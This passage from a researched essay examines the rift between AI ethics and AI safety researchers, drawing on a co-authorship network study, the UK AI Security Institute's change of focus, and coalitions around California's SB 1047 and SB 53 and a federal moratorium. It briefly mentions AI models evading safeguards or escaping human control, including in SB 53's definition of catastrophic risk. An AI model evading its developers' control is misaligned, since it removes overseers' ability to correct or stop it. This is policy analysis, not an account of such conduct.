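| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; ways to identify synthetic media; audits; liability for harm |
| *Stochastic Parrots* reply, March 2023 | Ways to identify synthetic media; disclosure of training data and architectures; accountability for builders; a say for affected people |
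| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no particular measure |
| *Nature* editorial, June 2023 | An end to doomsday narratives; action on actual risks; a more diverse summit |

The first two overlap most, on synthetic media and on holding companies accountable for their products. They also share the principle that technology executives should not decide alone. The overlap is only partial. For example, disclosing a model's architecture lets outsiders examine it but could also help a rival build a stronger system, which supporters of a pause would oppose. The pause was the long-term side's central demand, and the reply did not support it.

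Stix and Maas were right that the near-term and long-term communities could support some of the same policies. But this did little to reduce hostility between them in the spring of 2023, because they were also competing to define what the public debate was about.

### Objections to the ideology

Some critics distrust the long-term community because of the ideas it grew out of. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to overlapping movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their ideas include enhancing human beings, colonising space and letting the far future guide what people do now. Gebru and Torres connect this tradition with eugenics. The *Stochastic Parrots* reply had made a shorter version of the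 argument, calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and associating the Future of Life Institute with a future of "trillions of digital people".

Häggström attributes to Torres a prediction that matters to anyone considering an alliance. On this account, safety researchers may call for a slowdown today, but they share their origins with people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and they will join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Torres thinks superintelligence would be bad even then, because it is a Western and colonial project.

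Häggström agrees that the laboratory heads have behaved in the way Torres describes, and says that until recently safety researchers hardly dared to propose slowing AI down, for fear of looking like Luddites. But he objects to the method, which he calls "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of misusing a quotation from Hinton, who had said that superintelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, they cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

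Häggström is right that the history of an idea can't show whether it is true. A machine could escape control even if the first people to worry about it held repugnant views. He also suggests that safety researchers should rely less on longtermism in public. Most people don't need a theory about future generations to object to themselves and their families dying within a few years. This answers much of the ideological objection, since someone can fear extinction without hoping for posthumans or digital people.

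This doesn't fully answer Torres's prediction, which is about what the allies would do later. Many safety researchers want to build superintelligence once it is safe. A critic who never wants it built could support the same slowdown, but she would be right to expect the alliance to end once the safety researchers were satisfied that it was safe. It would be sensible for the allies to state this disagreement at the start, as Kapoor and his co-authors did with theirs about handing decisions to AI.

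Häggström also suggests reasons why critics dismiss existential risk. One, which he labels as speculation, is that people used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. Critics are unlikely to welcome a psychological explanation of their views, even a speculative one, from someone who wants them as allies, just as safety researchers resent hearing that their fears are a religion.

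### Objections to who decides

*Nature*'s complaint about a homogeneous group and the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers' demand that gig workers and migrants be heard are both about who has authority. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson applied the objection to safety itself, arguing that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow.

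The long-term community accepts part of this. According to the pause letter, unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and *Don't slip into binary thinking* lists the need for many disciplines and perspectives as common ground. The two sides disagree about what to do when the public and the experts differ. Price and Connelly's first rule for new risks is to listen to the experts, as far as they can be identified. Their critics reply that choosing the experts already settles much of the argument. A computer scientist may know more than a migrant about how a model could evade its safeguards, but probably less about what an automated border system does to people.

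This objection applies to the bridging proposals too. Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone, and Stix and Maas all addressed researchers and policy experts, so even if all those experts had accepted the proposals, content moderators would still have had no say. The proposals could be extended fairly easily to include such people, because no one needs a degree to support a policy agreement. But more participants would bring more reasons and demands, making agreement harder to reach.

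### Objections to money and research culture

Near-term critics also object to how the long-term community produces and spreads its ideas. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and its own kind of research. Its members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations. If people get their beliefs, jobs and grants from the same network, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

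*Don't slip into binary thinking* reports similar complaints, including that the long-term side is better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions, and that it has handled conflicts of interest badly. The paper adds that some on the long-term side dispute that there is any imbalance of resources.

Price and Connelly offer the best general reply. They accept that decision-makers may consider a person's motives when these affect the credibility of the person's advice, but otherwise treat attacks on motives as irrelevant. They also note that many leading scientists in universities and companies share the concern about extinction, so it isn't confined to one network. Hinton and Bengio had long careers in AI before they began to warn about it, so it is hard to attribute the concern to philanthropic grants, although grants may still explain why so many people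 work on it and which solutions they prefer.

The criticism applies more to the bridging proposals than to the risk itself. An institute funded to reduce existential risk has an interest in describing the two communities as natural partners, because partners would be less likely to campaign against its funding. A near-term researcher could reasonably want to see what the institute would give up before believing that description.

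Häggström thinks the hostility is mostly on one side. He expected both groups to be telling each other to be quiet, but found that such demands came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethicists. Safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever resented the ethicists' actual work. His evidence is his own reading and conversations. Ethicists may have demanded silence more often, but he leaves out a good deal of contempt from the safety camp. *Don't slip into binary thinking* cites people in that camp who dismissed near-term concerns as dumb or as a fight over status, and others who gloated about their media attention. It also reports the safety side's complaints that people mocked them as crazy and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect".

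By December 2023, the dispute had become sensitive enough that *Don't slip into binary thinking* omitted some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who had commented on drafts. It says that some critics reject bridging altogether but most people support it if it comes with reasonable concessions, though it cites no survey to support this.

### Later views

None of the original authors appears to have assessed in print whether their proposal worked. Baum came closest when he proposed a regrouping in 2018 and then a shared period in 2020, but he presented the second as a new idea rather than a correction of the first. Prunkl returned to the dispute in the 2026 analysis of the distraction argument but did not set out to examine whether clearer terms had helped.

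Looking back on several of the proposals, Häggström wants people to stop using "near-term" and "long-term", but for a different reason from Prunkl and Whittlestone's. In 2020 a leading forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts expected it within the decade. These shorter forecasts also weaken the old reply that there is plenty of time to deal with advanced AI later, though they give near-term researchers no new reason to trust the forecasters.

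## Whether researchers and institutions began to work together

Few people discussed the bridging proposals in print, but researchers from the two communities could have started working together anyway. Author lists show whether they wrote papers together. Several institutions tried to cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, and some later narrowed their scope.

### How the co-authorship study sorted papers

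In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Keywords alone had let in many irrelevant papers in a test, so they then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

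Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. They classed papers scoring 1 as pure safety, those scoring 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The collection had 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then labelled each author the same way, using the scores of all the author's papers.

These labels are based on vocabulary, so they match the two communities only roughly. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although the subjects overlap. The term "out-of-distribution" also captures people who only study unusual data, much as "robust" did in the systematic review of safety papers.

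The study's author network links people who wrote a paper together. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This removed 78 percent of the authors and left 4,564. A second network links papers that share an author.

### Measuring separation

Homophily is the tendency of people to form links within their own group more often than with outsiders. In an invented example, a network has 100 links, of which 45 join two safety authors, 40 join two ethics authors and 15 cross between the groups. This means 85 percent of the links are within a group, but that figure means little until we know how many links would cross by chance.

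The 100 links have 200 ends. Safety authors hold 2 × 45 + 15 = 105 of them, or 52.5 percent, and ethics authors hold the other 47.5 percent. If we paired the ends at random, the expected share of crossing links would be 2 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.499, or about 50 links. The assortativity coefficient, a measure devised by the physicist Mark Newman, compares the actual number with this one. For two groups it is

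*r* = 1 − (actual crossing links ÷ expected crossing links) = 1 − 15/49.9 ≈ 0.70.

A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means there are no links between the groups. The measure uses random mixing as its baseline because unequal groups can look separated even when they mix at random. If safety authors held 90 percent of the link ends, for example, random mixing would put 82 percent of links within a group. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) also measures homophily against random mixing, in its case by race and gender among computer science coauthors.

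Roytburg and Miller measured separation by the share of links that fall within a group, instead of Newman's coefficient. This share was 83.1 percent in the author network and 71.2 percent in the paper network. To test these figures against chance, they shuffled the labels while keeping the links, and separately rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links. Both tests suggest that chance alone would not produce this much separation.

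Their figures allow an estimate of Newman's coefficient. Of the links involving safety authors, 73.5 percent stay within safety, and of those involving ethics authors, 68.2 percent stay within ethics. Together with the overall figure, this implies that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups. Random mixing would give about 49 crossing links, so the coefficient is about 0.66, a strong separation close to that in the invented example.

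### The authors in the middle

These percentages are consistent only if the links counted involve just two groups. But Roytburg and Miller label 51 percent of the 4,564 authors as mixed and do not explain how they counted those authors.

Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have left out the mixed authors. They define pure safety and pure ethics authors as people who have written only pure papers in their own field, so the two groups could never have written a paper together and no link between them could exist. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned each mixed author to whichever field supplied more of that author's terms. In any case, their claim that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field is hard to reconcile with a network in which half the authors use both vocabularies.

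But a mixed author does not necessarily connect the two communities. Someone who has written nine papers on jailbreaking and one that mentions misinformation counts as mixed. The 51 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many people work in both fields, while the 83 percent figure probably overstates how separate the fields are. A better count would show the links among all three groups and require more than one passing mention to classify an author as mixed.

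### How few people carry the connections

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1 percent of authors (about 46 people) appear on 58 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent (about 228 people) appear on 88.1 percent. The study's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the results are for authors. They conclude that work across the two fields depends on a few people who act as brokers.

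The table gives the share of chains that pass through the top 5 percent, before and after the best-connected authors were removed from the network.

| Authors removed | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The dependence on a few people mostly reflects the network as a whole, because the top 5 percent would carry almost as many chains if the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller write that the connections decay far faster than in their random comparisons, but their own figures show a drop of about 37 percentage points in the actual network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. They have better evidence that prolific authors hold a disproportionate share of the links between groups, since removing the 400 best-connected authors raises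 the share of links within a group from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

The distances between authors also only partly fit the idea of two closed camps. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. But the share is 23.6 percent for safety–safety pairs and only 15 percent for ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author at this distance.

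### What shared authorship cannot show

The study cannot show whether the communities moved closer together, because Roytburg and Miller chart how many papers each field published per year but measure separation only for the whole period. Their data begin in 2020, after Baum's first proposal and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's comment had appeared. Calculating Newman's coefficient for each year at the same conferences would show whether it fell after 2021 or rose after the quarrels of 2023. Even a fall would not show that the proposals had worked, because the spread of large language models, which gave both communities the same systems to study, could also have caused it.

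People can also cooperate without writing papers together. A fairness researcher might read safety papers, or support the same audit law as someone who fears extinction, and the co-authorship network would show neither. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured active collaboration, not intellectual influence. Co-authorship is a particularly poor test of Stix and Maas's proposal, which was about policy. Citations would better show whether researchers had begun to notice relevant work by the other side, as Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped.

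Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaking while treating groups of people fairly. They also want conferences to create joint sessions with reviewers from both safety and ethics. They addressed their paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and observed that even its call for papers tends to put the two fields in separate tracks.

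### A joint report on checking companies' claims

One large collaboration took place just as the study's data begin. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made ten recommendations to help outsiders check what AI developers say about their systems. Its 59 authors, who included Stix, Prunkl and ÓhÉigeartaigh, came from 30 organisations, among them OpenAI, Google and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. None listed AI Now as an affiliation, although the paper covered many of that institute's concerns.

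Companies had published principles promising safe, fair and private AI, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they kept these promises. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep it safe rather than the manufacturer's advertising. They therefore recommended independent audits, sharing information about incidents, and "bias and safety bounties", which reward people for finding flaws. Because auditors can check claims about discrimination or dangerous behaviour, Brundage and colleagues did not have to decide which mattered more.

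This was a good practical basis for cooperation, a year before Stix and Maas described the general idea. But it was a single report from a workshop in April 2019, and it created no institution to keep the two subjects together. Five of its authors, including Prunkl, Stix and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, later worked together again when they helped to write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which has a narrower subject.

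### The Bletchley summit and its successors

At the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments' declaration addressed both communities' concerns. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it emphasised risks from the most advanced AI but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Most of the summit's roundtables on risks, however, dealt with subjects close to existential risk.

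In an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "closed door event" that had marginalised the people most affected by AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, AI Now and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The letter's examples of harm included a worker fired by an algorithm and a borrower unfairly profiled because of a postcode.

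The letter's signatories also argued that dealing with such harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Baum had made much the same argument from the long-term side. The signatories accepted that the two kinds of risk were connected, but objected to the choice of guests and to starting with the most speculative dangers. A bridging proposal that only explains the connection does not address these objections.

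Later summits kept the broader concerns in some form but dropped "safety" from their names. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 followed the Seoul summit of May 2024. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety in India and the Global South was closely tied to inclusion. The names and the foreword suggest that hosts gave social concerns more prominence, but they are weak evidence of what governments discussed.

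### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that its main concerns were AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control, and that it focused partly on misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The announcement and Hogarth's account could both be true if the work on bias had always been small. The institute's spending or staff numbers for each subject would show how much of that work it gave up.

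Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. The institute would concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse. He added that the government could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves. The institute therefore kept the long-term community's main concern and some present harms that are crimes, but dropped discrimination.

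Groups with different priorities criticised the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among those who expressed concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute warned that using advanced AI in defence could itself threaten national security, because such systems have cyber vulnerabilities. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American group concerned with catastrophic risk, called the change a potentially dangerous narrowing. It pointed out that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers faults in the system itself.

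The combination at the institute lasted about 15 months. Parliament has since taken up both subjects. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress, and criticises the lack of a single body to co-ordinate regulation. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee proposes prohibitions ranging from inappropriate uses of biometric data to the development of very powerful AI. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covered digital rights as well as containment and a power to stop dangerous systems. The committees can only recommend such measures.

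### The narrowing of the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, and its first full edition combined the two communities' subjects better than the summit had. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts led by Bengio, has sections on bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller say this edition largely neglects bias and fairness, but that criticism is unfair because the report has a section on bias.

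Their criticism fits the second edition, from February 2026, much better. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and acknowledge in a footnote that the earlier scope included bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The new edition still covers some present harms, including fraud, non-consensual intimate images and effects on jobs. It leaves broader concerns such as fairness to other assessments, particularly one by a new United Nations panel.

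The scope narrowed even though many people who had tried to connect the communities contributed to the report. Prunkl was one of two lead writers, and Stix and Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group. Maas, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone were informal reviewers. Deborah Raji, who had criticised safety research for overlooking how organisations use AI, helped to write the 2025 edition but was not in the 2026 writing group. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation. The lists do not show who wanted it, or why people joined or left.

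The organisers at Bletchley, the British government and Bengio's team all focused on risks from advanced AI and left discrimination mainly to others. This may be sensible, because a specialised body can study its subject in more depth. But it also gives people who work on discrimination less influence over the bodies that governments consult about the most powerful systems, which was one of the complaints in the civil society letter.

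The UN panel has taken on both subjects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July 2026 *Preliminary Report* covers subjects including security, economic effects, human rights, democracy and child safety. Bengio chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warns that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa says the forces driving AI forward will not deliver its benefits. It is too early to say whether the panel will stay this broad. The International AI Safety Report narrowed in its second edition, so the panel's next annual report, planned for a UN meeting in May 2027, will be a better test.

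## Whether political coalitions changed

Britain's AI institute and the International AI Safety Report initially covered subjects from both communities, then narrowed their scope. Campaigning organisations are freer to choose their partners and can sponsor a bill with a former rival. From 2024 onwards, several disputes over AI law gave the near-term and long-term communities a reason to work together. Some organisations did, though they could have done so without knowing about the bridging proposals.

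### What makes a coalition

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 to explain long political disputes in which people disagree about both goals and technical facts. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, revised it in a chapter with Christopher Weible. The framework covers everyone who regularly tries to influence one area of policy, such as water in California, including researchers and journalists as well as legislators and lobbyists. It sorts their beliefs into three levels:

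- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much the welfare of different groups matters. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole area of policy. They include how serious its problems are, what causes them, and how much authority government should have over markets. These are also very hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the detailed rules of one programme. New evidence changes these most easily.

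People form an advocacy coalition if they share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Strong coordination means making a common plan and carrying it out, while weak coordination can mean just watching what allies do and responding in a way that helps them.

Sharing a secondary belief is not enough to put two groups in the same coalition. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might both support restrictions on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. This would resemble Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, and they would remain in opposing coalitions.

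The two AI communities disagree about which problems are most serious, but most people in both want government to have more authority over AI companies. Both are policy core beliefs. Sabatier and Weible observe that disagreement about some core beliefs can divide a coalition internally without breaking it up. In California, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine protected areas, but they disagreed about the causes of the problem and coordinated in separate groups. The AI communities could similarly be two branches of one coalition in favour of regulation, rather than separate coalitions. If so, they should unite when somebody threatens regulation itself and divide over what a particular law covers.

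Sabatier and Weible also describe a "devil shift", people's tendency to overestimate their opponents' power and malice. This draws them closer to their allies and makes them avoid their opponents. The devil shift may have contributed to the quarrels of 2023, when near-term critics complained that talk of extinction was dominating public debate, although journalists wrote more about discrimination and privacy than about extinction.

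### Signs of influence

If the bridging proposals changed political coalitions, organisers might cite them, or the authors and their colleagues might help run a campaign. Cooperation between the two communities should also begin after the proposals appeared, among people who could have read them, and no other cause should be enough to explain it.

The most important question is whether something else better explains an alliance. A lack of citations proves little, because campaigners seldom cite academic papers, even ones they have learned from. But if an alliance would have formed anyway, the proposal did not cause it, even if it happens to describe it. Under the framework, other causes to look for include disasters, economic change and shifts in public opinion.

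Sabatier and Weible study change over a decade or more, because beliefs respond slowly to new information. Stix and Maas published their proposal in 2021, so it may be too early to see its full effect.

### A bill that divided the communities

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about the most powerful AI models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With the amendments a committee proposed that summer, the bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and to hire outside auditors starting in 2028.

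According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement about extinction; Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Encode was founded in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It therefore started with software much like the sentencing tools that concern near-term researchers, and moved on to catastrophic risk on its own.

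Most of the 39 supporters listed in the committee's analysis were AI safety groups and start-ups. The exceptions included the Latino Community Foundation and SEIU California, a service workers' union. Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would support the bill only if legislators amended it. No organisation known mainly for work on algorithmic discrimination was on the list.

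National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several feminist groups later joined the bill's supporters by writing to Governor Gavin Newsom, as did more than 120 actors and producers. The actors and producers wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, one open letter showed a specific interest in existential risk, and one of the actors, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, was a long-time effective altruist. Some of this apparently new support therefore came from people who already shared the long-term community's concerns.

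The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* comes closer to what Stix and Maas proposed. Its signatories wrote that they did not all agree about which risks were most concerning, but that future systems posed a real risk of mass harm. However, the disagreement they set aside was fairly small. They also said they were especially concerned about models more advanced than any that existed, so someone who thought such models were a distraction would have had little reason to sign.

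Alex Hanna, head of research at DAIR, the institute founded by Timnit Gebru, told KQED that legislators had concentrated too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that works on technology's economic effects, thought the passage of SB 1047 was important progress, though California still had "gaping holes" in its AI regulation.

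Gordon's organisation had lobbied for a different bill that year, AB 2930, which would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. KQED attributes the failure to the narrowing and describes heavy lobbying by technology companies, as well as opposition from nearly 100 companies in other industries, including Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. AB 2930 would have affected any company that used AI for important decisions about people, while SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe that legislators passed, applied only to developers of the largest models. AB 2930 would therefore have had more opponents even without any discussion of extinction, so its failure is not clear evidence that catastrophic risk distracted legislators from discrimination.

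The two bills also shared some opponents, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, an objection a near-term critic might also make. Yet technology companies also lobbied against AB 2930, which regulated applications. Having the same opponents was evidently not enough to bring the two communities together in 2024.

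Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, after a debate that exposed rifts among researchers, companies and policymakers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

### A narrower bill with broader support

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects certain whistleblowers. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

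Encode and a state affiliate of the Economic Security Project sponsored this bill too, joined by the Secure AI Project. Its more than 50 supporters included long-term organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, whose members had helped to write *AI 2027*. The California Federation of Labor Unions and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also supported it, as did TechEquity's political arm. Oakland Privacy now backed it without conditions. DAIR, AI Now and the EFF were not listed. The committee's list for SB 1047 predates many of that bill's endorsements, so comparing the two lists overstates how much support grew.

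Some of these groups supported SB 53 for reasons unrelated to extinction. StateScoop reported that several advocacy groups, including Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy, urged Newsom to sign the bill, arguing that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged nearly two decades earlier. A privacy campaigner can accept that argument without expecting AI to escape human control, so SB 53 is a reasonable example of groups supporting the same measure for different reasons.

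SB 53 mostly reflects the long-term community's concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but not discrimination or privacy harms. The law protects whistleblowers only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents and they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who discovered that a model was biased would have to rely on California's general protections, even though whistleblower protection had seemed the easiest policy for the two communities to share.

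Labour and consumer groups gained some influence elsewhere in the bill. A consortium of 14 members will design CalCompute, a public computing service for research, if the legislature funds it. Three members must represent affected workers, and another three will come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 1047 would have created a board with guaranteed seats for industry, academia and open-source developers, but none for workers. However, the CalCompute consortium won't supervise AI companies.

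Legislators had also weakened the bill in response to its opponents. They removed mandatory audits and protection for contractors who report dangers, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Those concessions and the support of the AI company Anthropic may explain its success as well as the broader alliance does.

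### United against a ban on state laws

The broadest cooperation between the communities came in the spring of 2025, when House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. On 14 May, a House committee approved the ban as part of a budget bill. Five days later, about 140 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to the leaders of Congress.

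The signatories included DAIR, Data & Society and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which all work on present harms. Encode also signed, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on risks from advanced AI among other subjects. DAIR had criticized the bill Encode sponsored in 2024, but both now defended the states' power to pass such bills.

Most of the harms listed in the letter were near-term, such as discrimination, sexualised conversations between chatbots and children, and deepfake pornography. The letter also warned that AI might help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. The organisations wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill but were united against this one.

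The letter fits Stix and Maas's proposal well, because its signatories could oppose the ban for incompatible reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes the National Conference of State Legislatures, which argued that the ban undermined the division of power between states and the federal government. A legislator could hold that view without worrying about AI at all.

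Defending existing powers is easier than writing a new law. The ban threatened both discrimination laws and catastrophic-risk laws, so the two communities could oppose it without deciding which harms an auditor should test for. Such questions make it hard for them to work together on most policies.

Other alliances opposed the same ban. Encode and three youth and child-safety groups led a letter from 77 organisations, arguing mainly that the ban would leave children unprotected, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 civil rights organisations sent their own letter in June. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from state legislators that Encode, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise. Encode therefore worked closely with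 child-safety groups, while the civil rights groups also campaigned separately.

In Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*, more than 140 organisations objected to a revised ban tied to billions of dollars for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin suggests that many senators had their own objections, so it is hard to say how much the letters mattered.

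### Europe's code and a statement on superintelligence

Two other cases from 2025 involved no common threat. One was the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Early drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess risks including large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers might consider.

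Civil society groups objected, as did some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final code still requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights, but the drafters dropped discrimination from the list of risks that developers must always assess. That list has only four items: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation concerns both communities, while the other three are closer to the long-term community's priorities.

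In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

This alliance united people across political parties more clearly than it united the two communities. A near-term researcher who thinks talk of superintelligence is industry hype would be reluctant to demand a ban on it, because the demand implies that companies might soon build it. The statement also contained nothing for someone mainly concerned about biased sentencing.

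The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Organisers | Near-term side | Long-term side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024: risk assessments and audits | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | TechEquity called its passage progress; DAIR's head of research criticised it; the EFF wanted amendments | Redwood Research and many other safety groups supported it | Newsom vetoed it |
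| SB 53, 2025: transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy and unions supported it; DAIR, AI Now and the EFF were not listed | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and AI Futures Project supported it | Newsom signed it |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025: every lever available to states | Demand Progress | DAIR, Data & Society and civil rights groups signed the letter | Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed; the Future of Life Institute did not | The Senate removed the ban |
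| EU code of practice, 2025: mandatory risk assessment | Experts working for the European Commission | Civil society groups objected to the third draft | Bengio chaired a working group | The list of mandatory risks omits discrimination |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025: a conditional ban | Future of Life Institute | Little in it addressed present harms | Bengio and Hinton signed | No government adopted the ban |

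A name's absence from a list of supporters or signatories is weak evidence of disagreement. A national organisation may take no position on a California bill, and a group can oppose a ban without signing someone else's letter.

### The return of audits and of federal bans

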